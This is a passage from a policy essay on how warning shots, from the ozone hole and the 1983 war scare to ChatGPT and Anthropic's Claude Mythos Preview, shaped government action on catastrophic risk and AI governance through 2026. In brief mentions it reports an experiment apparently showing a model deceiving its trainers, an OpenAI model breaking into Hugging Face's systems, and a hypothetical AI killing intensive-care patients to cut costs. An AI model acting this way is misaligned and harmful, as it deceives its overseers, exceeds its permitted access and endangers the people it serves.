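The discovery gave politicians a reason to hurry, but much of the work was already done. The UN Environment Programme had been working towards an agreement for years, and governments signed a framework convention in Vienna in the year the hole became news. DuPont, a leading chemical company, expected to profit from selling its alternatives to CFCs, so it stopped opposing a treaty and began to support one. Ronald Reagan's administration generally disliked regulation but argued for strong limits. His secretary of state, George Shultz, had found the scientific evidence convincing and pushed for the limits within the administration.

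When DuPont switched sides, it lowered C for every politician who would otherwise have had to fight the company. The Montreal Protocol also raised r by restricting trade with countries that didn't join. The treaty nominally counts as level 5 because governments gave up a useful and profitable family of chemicals, but substitutes were on the way, so they gave up less than it seems.

The hole was also discovered through measurement rather than a disaster, and nobody could point to a person who had died of it. Politicians could still understand what it meant, because Molina and Rowland had given the explanation eleven years earlier.

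### What moved Reagan

Reagan kept a diary, so the nuclear war scare of 1983 offers a rare chance to follow a president's beliefs almost day by day. He already believed that nuclear war would be a catastrophe. The papers for his first full briefing on American nuclear war plans, in February 1982, predicted up to 80 million American losses after a Soviet attack, according to the History News Network's *Reagan's Nuclear War Briefing Declassified*. In March 1983, in the speech in which he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", he also called for nuclear weapons to disappear one day. He had less reason to believe that Soviet leaders might start a war because they were afraid of him.

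On 10 October 1983, at Camp David, President Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys the town of Lawrence, Kansas. In his *Diary Entry* for that day, Reagan (1983) called the film "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". But he concluded that the United States must do everything it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy.

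From 2 to 11 November 1983, NATO ran Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In earlier years the imaginary forces had started on general alert, but this time the staff also rehearsed the steps from normal readiness up to that alert. Relations between the superpowers were already very bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Western Europe.

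The Soviet military reacted more strongly to Able Archer than to previous exercises. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exercise quotes a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers. According to the board, Soviet commanders put air units on alert, suspended almost all their flights and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. The board concluded that at least some Soviet forces were apparently preparing to pre-empt or retaliate against a NATO strike.

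American intelligence saw part of this at the time but raised no alarm. The board wrote that analysts had "no context by which to judge behavior". At first they saw nothing odd in the suspended flights, because the suspension coincided with a Soviet holiday. They learned the extent of the alert only two weeks after the exercise ended.

Reagan's next relevant diary entry, on 18 November, came a week after Able Archer. He wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that somebody ought to tell them, without going soft, that no American had any such intention. He had just talked to Shultz about new channels to Moscow. The same day he received a briefing on the plan for a nuclear attack that he had asked for in October 1981, and found it "most sobering". Yet in the same entry he dismissed *The Day After*, a film ABC was about to broadcast, as "anti-nuke" propaganda. Shultz was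 to appear on ABC straight afterwards, and the administration was to present the film as a reason to carry on as before. About 100 million Americans watched it, according to the summary printed with Reagan's entry for 20 November.

On 16 January 1984 Reagan gave a televised speech telling the Soviet Union that he wanted "more than deterrence" and offering talks on reducing nuclear arsenals. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech quotes his diary entry from that evening, in which he explained that he had meant to counter Soviet propaganda that the Americans were insincere about peace, and to leave an opening for the Soviets if they meant what they said. The speech impressed America's allies more than it did the Soviets. The West German foreign minister danced for joy as he read it, according to his aides, while the Soviet news agency TASS called it propaganda.

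Reagan was apparently still revising his opinion five months later. In his *Diary Entry* of 14 June, Reagan (1984) wrote that the Soviets might well be plotting against America, but "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat". He wanted to meet Konstantin Chernenko, the new Soviet leader, to find out.

Arms control followed slowly. The Soviet Union had walked out of the Geneva talks on medium-range missiles on 23 November 1983, and American officials spent 1984 trying to restart negotiations, succeeding in January 1985. Two months later Chernenko died and Mikhail Gorbachev replaced him. Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva that year and in Reykjavik in 1986, where the talks broke down over Reagan's plan for a missile defence system. They signed a treaty on medium-range missiles in Washington in December 1987, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Checklist for the Moscow Summit*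 (1988). Both countries gave up a whole class of weapons, which was a major act of restraint, but they did so four years after the scare and after the Soviet leadership had changed.

### Did the scare change his policy?

Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that Reagan reversed his policy toward the Soviet Union in the last weeks of 1983. *Reagan's Plan*, the Hoover Institution's review of her book, notes that on 31 October Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, described the Soviet Union as the greatest possible threat to American and global security, and that by 16 January 1984 Reagan was going out of his way to stress what the two countries had in common. Fischer attributes the change to a growing fear that confrontation could get out of hand. American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* lists the three events she thinks caused it: the shooting down of the airliner,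 *The Day After* and Able Archer.

The dates don't fit her argument well. Reagan knew about the airliner and had seen the film before Dam gave his speech. Both could still have contributed, because a president's change of heart may take weeks to reach a deputy's speeches. But only Able Archer falls between the two speeches she cites, and there is little evidence that Reagan knew how the Soviets had reacted to it.

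The best evidence comes from Robert McFarlane, then Reagan's national security adviser. In a 2009 interview cited by the National Security Archive (2013), he recalled that the Soviet reaction was on the president's mind during a trip to Asia from 8 to 14 November, and that they discussed it several times. However, apart from one intelligence bulletin of 10 November, the State Department historians found no document reporting the alert to Reagan or other senior policymakers. They conclude that what prompted Reagan's remark about Soviet paranoia "remains unclear". McFarlane may have been remembering a spoken report, or he may have misdated to November something he learned later.

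A simpler possibility is that Reagan got the idea from a memo about new channels to Moscow, which McFarlane sent him on 16 November, two days before Reagan wrote the idea down. McFarlane wrote that analysts and visitors returning from the Soviet Union were all reporting "a high level of anxiety" there. In that case, Reagan need not have heard anything about Able Archer.

Other documents suggest that the turn had begun well before November. The State Department's *Preface* to its papers on the period starts with a directive that Reagan signed on 17 January 1983. The directive set out a four-part agenda for dealing with the Soviet Union, including arms control. Shultz and others spent the year trying to carry it out against resistance from colleagues such as Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, who thought negotiation futile.

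On 19 November 1983, a small secret group met at Shultz's breakfast table on Reagan's orders to review policy toward the Soviet Union. According to the minutes in the Reagan Library's *Saturday Group Notes* (1983), Shultz said that regular contacts had started that spring, but the shooting down of the airliner had disrupted plans for more. McFarlane thought that three years of rearmament and economic recovery had put America in a strong position to talk. Vice President George Bush worried that the public was uneasy about the lack of communication. Someone had already started work on a speech. Nobody mentioned Able Archer. Lawrence Eagleburger, a State Department official, came closest when he said that the Soviets could be dangerous when in trouble and that the United States should reduce the potential for miscalculation.

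On this evidence, the continuity account explains Reagan's policy better. The scare may still have changed what he believed about Soviet fears. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Able Archer at 35* (2018) describes a president who became concerned about those fears as the scare approached its peak, and the two diary entries fit that description. This could have made Reagan more willing to pursue talks he already wanted for other reasons, though nobody can say by how much.

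Reagan's intelligence agencies were slower to take the scare seriously. According to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021), the CIA's top officials dismissed it as propaganda for more than a year, although Britain had passed on warnings from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for the British. An official estimate in May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. In June, William Casey, the CIA's director, sent Reagan a memo that leaned towards the opposite view. He reasoned that bluster takes little effort, whereas the Soviet armed forces had taken expensive steps such as delaying troop rotations and ending their help with the harvest. In Bayesian terms, he thought a government that was afraid was much more likely to take those steps than one that was pretending. The next day, the estimate's main drafters urged him to tone the message down.

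Reagan seems to have concluded that the Soviets might be scared before he had Casey's memo, and before most of the CIA did. He wrote that diary entry on 14 June and the memo is dated 19 June, though the National Security Archive's introduction to these papers implies that he weighed Casey's indicators first. Segerie's rule of thumb that a president's opinion is the average of his advisers' opinions fits this case only if Reagan gave Shultz far more weight than the intelligence agencies.

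Historians also disagree about whether there was any real danger. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Simon Miles used archives from across the former Warsaw Pact and found no sign that Soviet leaders expected an attack. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, met on 15 and 24 November and spent most of its time on domestic business. By Miles's account, the military alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to the use of nuclear weapons, when frightened commanders would have wanted the alert most. He thinks the story rests too heavily on Gordievsky, who described a KGB telegram that nobody has found in the archives.

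Others reply that some Politburo records remain classified, and that Yuri Andropov, then the Soviet leader, was in hospital and could have held the important conversations at his bedside. American intelligence made public in 2021 indicates that one Soviet air commander ordered preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The order doesn't show that Soviet leaders were afraid, but an accident among armed and nervous units could have been dangerous even if they weren't.

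Miles accepts that some people in the West may have sincerely believed in a near miss that never happened. If he is right, the 1983 scare was a false alarm that made a leader more careful. An alarming AI incident could also make leaders more careful and later turn out to have a mundane explanation, but officials who feel misled might then be harder to persuade next time.

### Five conditions for an agreement

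According to one explanation of why only some warnings lead to international agreements, five conditions should be in place when a warning arrives. An institution should have the expertise and standing to bring governments together, the cause should be clear, the harm should cross borders, the main powers' political interests should favour cooperation, and someone should have a solution ready. The last two conditions correspond closely to Kingdon's politics and policy streams.

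COVID-19 is an example of a disaster with weak follow-through. The World Health Organization already existed, and smaller outbreaks had served as warnings. SARS in 2003 had led governments to strengthen the international health regulations, while Ebola in 2014 had led mostly to calls for better coordination. After COVID-19, governments took more than three years to negotiate a Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in 2025. It is legally binding, but nobody can enforce it, the United States stayed out, and the negotiators left the sharing of pathogens unresolved. AI Impacts found that suspicion of a laboratory leak had led to some efforts to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, but to no significant change in policy by 2023.

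| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | 1983 war scare | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the UN Environment Programme | Partly: the Geneva talks, until the walkout | Yes, the World Health Organization |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, analysts disputed the danger itself | Origin of the virus disputed |
| Cross-border harm | No | Yes | Yes | None, though both sides faced the danger | Yes |
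| Aligned politics | Little need felt | Yes | Yes | Not until 1985 or later | No |
| Ready solution | Yes, for the United States | Yes | Yes | Partly: cuts already under discussion | Partly |
| Agreement | None | Two conventions in five months | Protocol in two years | Missile treaty after four years | Weak treaty after five years |

Only the two quick successes meet all five conditions, but this doesn't show how much each condition contributes. Three Mile Island and COVID-19 both already had an institution in place, so an institution is not enough. COVID-19 did terrible harm across borders, so that isn't enough either. Aligned politics best separates the successes from the failures, but it nearly restates the result, because it is hard to test whether governments' interests favoured cooperation in 1986 without looking at whether they cooperated.

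These cases are also not a random sample. The researchers who proposed the conditions picked well-documented events that people already bring up in discussions of AI, and they derived the conditions from the same events the conditions are supposed to explain. The sample leaves out warnings that everyone ignored and then forgot. If there were many of those, and some met all five conditions, the pattern would not hold.

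The 1983 war scare is a slightly fairer test, because the list of conditions was not drawn from it. The conditions predict no agreement in 1983 or 1984, and there was none. Gorbachev later changed Soviet policy, and an agreement on missiles followed. The case fits, though it is again unclear what "aligned politics" means.

Costly restraint can also come about without a clear cause. In the late 1990s, opposition to genetically modified food rose by ten percentage points or more in many European countries, and national bans grew into something close to a moratorium across the European Union. AI Impacts says that mad cow disease, which came from feeding cattle meat and bone meal, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep both contributed, though neither had much to do with genetically modified crops. AI Impacts did not check all its sources thoroughly, so this causal claim needs some caution. But if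 it is even partly right, people who expect an AI disaster to produce good policy should worry about which technology the public will blame and what they will blame it for.

AI would meet few of the conditions on the list at present. No AI body combines technical staff, legal drafters and acceptance by rival powers as the IAEA does. If an AI system brought down a power grid, investigators might have to determine whether the cause was a fault in the model, a careless operator or a hostile hacker, without fallout to trace back to its source.

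### Whether it takes a disaster

The LessWrong author who expects governments to act without a disaster thinks all such comparisons use the wrong cases. Politicians could safely wait for an oil spill or a reactor accident because they were unlikely to be among the dead. A single AI incident could kill everyone, including politicians, and it might come without a smaller disaster first. Once politicians understand this, the author argues, they will treat AI as they would treat a possible war with a rival power. The author's precedent is nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments understood before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament and disagreed only about the details.

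The precedent is good evidence that governments can believe in a catastrophic danger before it causes any harm, since officials in several countries accepted the physicists' warnings before anyone had died or the weapon had been demonstrated. It is much weaker evidence that belief leads to restraint. The governments that believed the physicists set out to build the bomb, which counts as level 0 on the response scale. The disarmament proposals came after Hiroshima, and they failed. Personal danger did not make leaders disarm either. Reagan and his Soviet counterparts would have been among the first targets in a nuclear war, yet both sides kept their arsenals for decades. A leader's fear for his own life raises L, but it does not raise r if the rival keeps his weapons.

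The ozone hole supports the author's argument better. Governments acted at level 4 or above on the basis of a measurement, before anyone could identify a person who had been harmed. But they also had substitutes for the chemicals they were giving up, and frontier AI has no obvious substitute.

Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, doubts the value of disasters as warnings for another reason. She thinks an event warns only people who already understand what it would mean. As an example, she imagines an AI system that runs intensive care machines and kills several thousand patients because it has calculated that this will reduce costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power failure, another a bad software update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on an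 explanation or lost interest, and some are debating whether doctors should have kept the patients alive at all.

Elmore thinks a warning is effective only if people already know that such an event would confirm the danger, they recognise it quickly, and it points to something they can do. Most of the work therefore comes before the event, in conversations and campaigning. She says, for example, that many people in AI safety had expected to treat evidence of a model deceiving its trainers as a reason to stop everything. But when Anthropic published an experiment that seemed to show such deception, the experts argued about what it meant and the chance to act passed.

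The historical cases mostly support her view. Politicians understood why the ozone hole mattered because a theory of ozone depletion had existed since 1974. In November 1983, American analysts saw Soviet aircraft stand down in the middle of a crisis and attributed it to a public holiday, because nobody had told them that the Soviets might be afraid. Chernobyl is a partial exception. Few Europeans needed a theory to object to radioactive rain, although the public had been reading about fallout for thirty years.

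One of Elmore's readers agreed that groundwork is necessary but thought she had attacked a weak version of the idea. If attention comes in bursts, advocates should have policy proposals ready, build relationships with officials, and avoid risking their credibility on claims that will sound reasonable only after something has gone wrong. These priorities differ from those of steady persuasion, even if the weekly work looks much the same.

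A reader of the LessWrong essay made a more basic objection: reasoning about self-interest seldom changes anyone's mind. The reader argued that most people hold their beliefs emotionally and revise them only after a visceral experience. They find it hard to learn from history and even harder to learn from abstract predictions. But the reader did not think people had to die first, because a vivid and well-researched scenario, a film or even a video game might have the same effect.

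*The Day After* is a very good test of that idea. The film was vivid, 100 million people saw it, and so did Reagan, the only American who could order a nuclear strike. It clearly upset him, but he took it as an argument for the deterrent he was already building, and within six weeks his staff were planning how to use the film to defend their existing policy.

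## ChatGPT, the AI summits and the retreat of 2025

Like Sputnik, OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 was a warning shot that did no damage but showed that something was possible. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, according to the newsletter The Option Space. Within four months, 58% of American adults had heard of it, according to a Pew poll cited by Kraus (2025) in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. Officials could also judge it for themselves in a browser, whereas a warning about AI usually reaches a minister through a company and several layers of staff.

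In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which later funded IST's survey, published an open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful models, and thousands of people signed it. In May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before Congress. Later that month he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

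Companies and investors saw ChatGPT as an opportunity. Google's management declared a "code red", Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI, and the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023. A demonstration is a flawed warning because it can also attract investment. Chernobyl made nobody want more reactors, but ChatGPT was evidence of both AI's capability and how much money it could make. In the decision rule, it probably raised p for many officials, but it also raised C, because restraint now meant giving up something valuable.

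### What persuaded Biden and Sunak

In March 2023 Arati Prabhakar, President Joe Biden's science adviser, took a laptop into the Oval Office and showed him ChatGPT, as Levy recounts in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*. They asked it about a fairly obscure legal case that Biden knew, then had it explain the case as if to a first grader and rewrite it as a legal brief and a song. According to another profile, *Arati Prabhakar*, Biden immediately wanted to know how people would use it, what other countries were doing and what the risks were.

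Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led work on Biden's executive order on AI, said the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. He also thought the government had acted too late on social media. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that the fake images and sounds led him to prioritise labelling AI-generated content, and that he wanted to stop scammers from imitating people's relatives on the phone.

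Like Reagan, Biden watched a film at Camp David, *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Reed, who watched it with him, said that Biden would have found plenty to worry about in it if he hadn't been concerned already. The film came out in July, four months after the demonstration in the Oval Office, so at most it strengthened a concern he already had.

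These accounts come from Biden's own aides, who had reason to present him as engaged, but none of them said that he expected mass deaths or a loss of human control. They describe him reacting mostly to fraud and deception, which he could see and hear for himself. Politics also played a part. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* traces the policy to Biden and Reed's shared belief that the big technology companies had become arrogant and that Washington had let them escape the consequences.

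Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, changed direction in about two months. In March 2023 his government published a white paper that promised a "pro-innovation" approach and no immediate legislation. In May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. In June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

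In a speech that October, Sunak warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of it completely. He added that people need not lose sleep over this yet, and that Britain would not rush to regulate. Someone with a low p who followed the decision rule would do roughly the same, taking the easy measures now and leaving the more burdensome ones for later. A summit also offered prestige. Boak and O'Brien wrote at the time that Sunak hoped to make Britain a hub for AI safety.

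In *Generative AI, generating crisis* (2025), Sarah Cheung of the University of Edinburgh finds that Britain changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis and a framing of AI as a threat to humanity. She argues that the ability to set the agenda on digital technology is becoming a distinct form of power. On this account, the people who persuaded ministers to see AI as an emergency influenced policy before anyone had drafted rules.

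Cheung's finding fits the dates, but a government can adopt a framing without believing much of it. Some also doubted that those issuing the warnings believed them. Cheung's earlier essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, reports that critics such as Meredith Whittaker ask why developers don't pause if the technology is so dangerous. Russell's prisoner's dilemma is one answer, but a minister who suspected that the companies' warnings were marketing had some reason to discount them.

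### Bletchley, Seoul and Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before Sunak's summit opened at Bletchley Park. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make leading developers share their safety test results with the government. This requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, more than any model known at the time had used. The order also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write safety standards. Agencies had 90 to 365 days to complete their tasks, with the earliest deadlines for safety and security.

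The reporting duty barely counts as level 4 on the response scale, which it reaches because companies had to obey it. It gave officials information but no power to stop a release, and it placed little burden on developers. Congress held hearings and discussed bills in 2023 and 2024 but passed no general law on AI safety, so the duty depended on a presidential order.

The Bletchley Declaration was a level 1 statement, notable mainly because both the United States and China signed it. The summit also commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety. The national AI safety institutes belong at level 2. Britain's grew out of a taskforce on advanced models, for which it had promised £100 million before the summit, and the United States launched its own institute that November. Japan, Canada and South Korea announced plans for others, and in late 2024 the United States announced an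 international network of them.

The voluntary commitments, at level 3, largely built on one another. Companies first made promises to the Biden White House. According to Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, the G7 then relied heavily on these promises for its 2023 code of conduct, which asked developers to test for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its most severe risks within limits that each company would set for itself.

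The European Union went further. It was already writing its AI Act when ChatGPT appeared, and the final Act imposed binding duties on developers of the most capable models. The EU therefore reached level 4 through a law, which is harder to withdraw than an executive order. Governments generally moved fastest where a bill or a set of promises already existed, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

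### The reversal

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three weeks later governments met in Paris for what the hosts now called the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €200 billion fund. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes organisations hurriedly moving presentations on security threats to nearby hotels. The scientific report that the Bletchley summit had commissioned was discussed in a back room, and delegates heard in the opening address that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

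JD Vance, the American vice president, complained in Paris of "hand-wringing about safety". Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The declaration contained nothing concrete about AI risks and did not mention the scientific report (Knott, *Paris AI Summit summary*), so it was at level 0 on catastrophic risk.

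The United States and Britain refused to sign, apparently for different reasons. Britain objected that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. Taken at face value, Britain was complaining that the declaration did too little, but the objection may also have been a convenient way to avoid a dispute with Washington.

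The G7's language narrowed in the same way. Kraus points out that its *Statement on AI for Prosperity*, issued in June 2025, did not contain the word "safety". It focused mainly on AI's effect on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on the technology. Counting words is a crude test, but the statement also left out biological threats, which the G7 had asked companies to test for in 2023.

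### Why the alarm faded

The change of president best explains the revocation. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal the order, which it said hindered innovation, so Trump did not need any new evidence about the risk. Kraus describes a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Biden's order had made this easier to argue because it covered civil rights and workers' rights as well as dangerous models.

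But Trump's election cannot explain why France changed its mind, because France had done so a year earlier. In late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Only about eighteen months before, France had proposed extending the act to such models. The French AI company Mistral was founded between the two events. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who had been France's minister for digital affairs and a founding member of Macron's party, warned that the act "could kill Mistral".

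Before it won the July 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding regulation for the developers of the most powerful models. Yet in January 2025 Keir Starmer, the new prime minister, introduced the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) as a plan to make Britain "an AI superpower". The government agreed in the plan to consult on legislation for the most powerful models, but Kraus found in August that it was still delaying. Shearer and Davies recall that Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, had said early in his tenure that the government needed "a sense of humility" in its dealings with companies such as Meta, Google and Microsoft.

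Hopes of economic growth explain more of the pattern than either election does. They were present in all three countries, and in France they came before the retreat. They also grew with the industry. By mid-2025 OpenAI claimed more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue, and politicians who wanted data centres had a concrete reason not to frighten investors.

Rivalry with China made these hopes more urgent, but its part in the first steps is easy to exaggerate. Trump had already revoked the order when, in late January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model caused record losses in Nvidia's shares and a Trump donor called it "AI's Sputnik moment". Biden had also competed hard with China, expanding controls on chip exports, and still imposed the reporting duty. A rival that carries on regardless lowers r for a measure that would slow developers a lot, such as a pause, but it is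 a weak reason to drop a duty that hardly slowed anyone down.

The last explanation is that nothing terrible had happened. By Bayes' rule, this should have changed beliefs very little. Suppose a visible AI disaster had a 10% chance of happening within two years if the danger was real, and a 1% chance if it was not. After two quiet years, an official who began at 2% should drop only to about 1.8%. Meanwhile, the models had become much more capable, which was a reason to raise the estimate. But politicians respond to what their voters and colleagues are talking about, and without an incident they could drop the subject with almost no political damage. None of the leaders cited the lack of disasters as the reason for changing policy, so the evidence for this explanation in 2025 is mostly circumstantial.

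### Why the institutes survived

The British and American institutes both survived the retreat, but under new names. After the Paris summit, the British institute became the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Months later, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

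The reporting duty placed demands on companies, while the American institute worked with them and required little money, so even a sceptical official could support it. This is a more likely explanation than legal protection for why the institute survived and the duty did not. Congress had created neither, so Trump could have closed the institute as easily as he revoked the order.

The institutes were also useful to people who did not believe in the danger. Any government that buys AI or worries about cyberattacks needs somebody who can test a model, and an administration that wants American standards to prevail abroad needs people to write them. In a single document, the British government promised to make the country an AI superpower, keep funding its institute and give it a basis in law. To survive, the institutes had to accept a narrower job. A body that has to justify itself by its usefulness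 to industry or national security may find it harder to tell a minister that a profitable model is too dangerous to release.

### The Paris Call and the UN's appeal

Macron invited leaders to discuss AI again on 9 November 2026, and this time he spoke of "real risks to our collective security". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that about 50 people took part, many by video. The resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security names loss of control as a risk. Developers promise to build in ways to shut down the models they run, including those still in training or used only in-house. They also agree to disclose known risks and, where appropriate, to support outside testing. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories commit to sharing warnings of serious incidents.

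Six governments and ten companies signed the Paris declaration on the first day. The text stayed open to endorsements, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, now including Britain and Japan, but its list of companies no longer included Japan's Sakana AI. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed. An OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer.

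The Paris Call is at level 3 because nobody faces a penalty for breaking it. CeSIA, Segerie's think tank, said it lacked enforcement power. It also sets no shared limits on risk. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, joined the discussion, but the United States, which had made its own voluntary accord with AI companies in September, did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Far fewer governments signed the Paris Call than signed at Bletchley, but it asks more of companies.

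Much was the same at the two Paris meetings. Macron was president of France, Trump was president of the United States, and governments wanted AI investment and feared falling behind China. By November 2026, though, governments had seen much more capable models and real incidents. The comparison suggests that the absence of visible harm mattered more in 2025 than it seemed to at the time. It doesn't prove this, because some companies' leaders were by then asking for a slowdown themselves, which made it politically easier for Macron to talk about danger.

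The United Nations had also been expanding its work on AI. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres announced that a scientific panel of 40 experts had been appointed, according to UN India. In June the panel warned that AI could do "catastrophic harm", either on its own or through deliberate misuse, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026). On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also urged them to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

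His appeal is a level 1 statement, and he cannot oblige any government to act on it. The Barbados summit document was mainly a request for investment in AI capacity in poorer countries, though participants also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the deadline. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris Call.

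## Claude Mythos Preview and the alarm in Washington, April to June 2026

The change in mood between the two Paris meetings owes a lot to an announcement on 7 April 2026. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, said it had trained a model called Claude Mythos Preview and would not sell it to the public. Mythos is a general-purpose model, but it writes code so well that it can also break into software. In the model's system card, a document describing its tests, Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". According to a summary of the card, hugobowne's *Overview*, Mythos succeeded 84% of the time in a test of attacks on version 147 of the Firefox browser, compared with 15% for an earlier Claude model.

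Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable model. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, according to Satellite Today's *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing for Cybersecurity* (2026). Eight weeks later, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

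### How big a jump it was

To break into a system, an attacker has to find a weakness in its software and then work out how to exploit it. On 11 June 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence that assessed the two skills separately.

There was strong evidence that Mythos was unusually good at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend. The similar scores that some sceptics cited for the two models often came from an early version of Mythos, or from tests so easy that both models came close to the maximum. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the finished version in a simulated attack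 on a network called Cooling Tower. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done.

Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was better than older models at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so the partners may have found more because they were searching much harder. Older models might have done as well with the same budget. The best evidence for this comes from curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was notably better than the earlier tools.

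Others doubted the claims about Mythos. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, quoted an expert who said "it smells overhyped to me" and objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model (Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*). The podcast host Rob Wiblin, whom some had accused of alarmism about the model, put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at "50/50" (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*). The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly. But the institute's researchers could not tell whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported for the news site Digit.

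Epoch AI concluded that the abilities were more than hype, and that if everyone had them, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. That risk matters more to a government than whether Mythos broke the trend. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought that Mythos was in some respects on trend, but that AI hacking had crossed a threshold and become "quite scary". Even if Mythos was on trend, an official who had ignored the trend until then would have had good reason to be startled.

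### From the first calls to the cancelled signing

Anthropic was in an awkward position to warn the government. In late February, after a dispute over how the military could use the company's AI, President Trump had told the government to stop using its products, and the Pentagon had said it would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Officials still reacted quickly. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's September reconstruction of the episode. A senior official described the model's arrival as a "red flashing light", and urgent calls went on around the clock for days. Officials feared that someone would use such a model for damaging cyberattacks. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, worried that attacks could destabilise the banking system. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's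 AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) traces his interest to warnings about the Federal Reserve's payment systems. Banks feared an outage that would make it hard for them to send money. According to ThePrint, many banks run on old technology, and officials in the United States, Canada and Britain met bank leaders to discuss Mythos.

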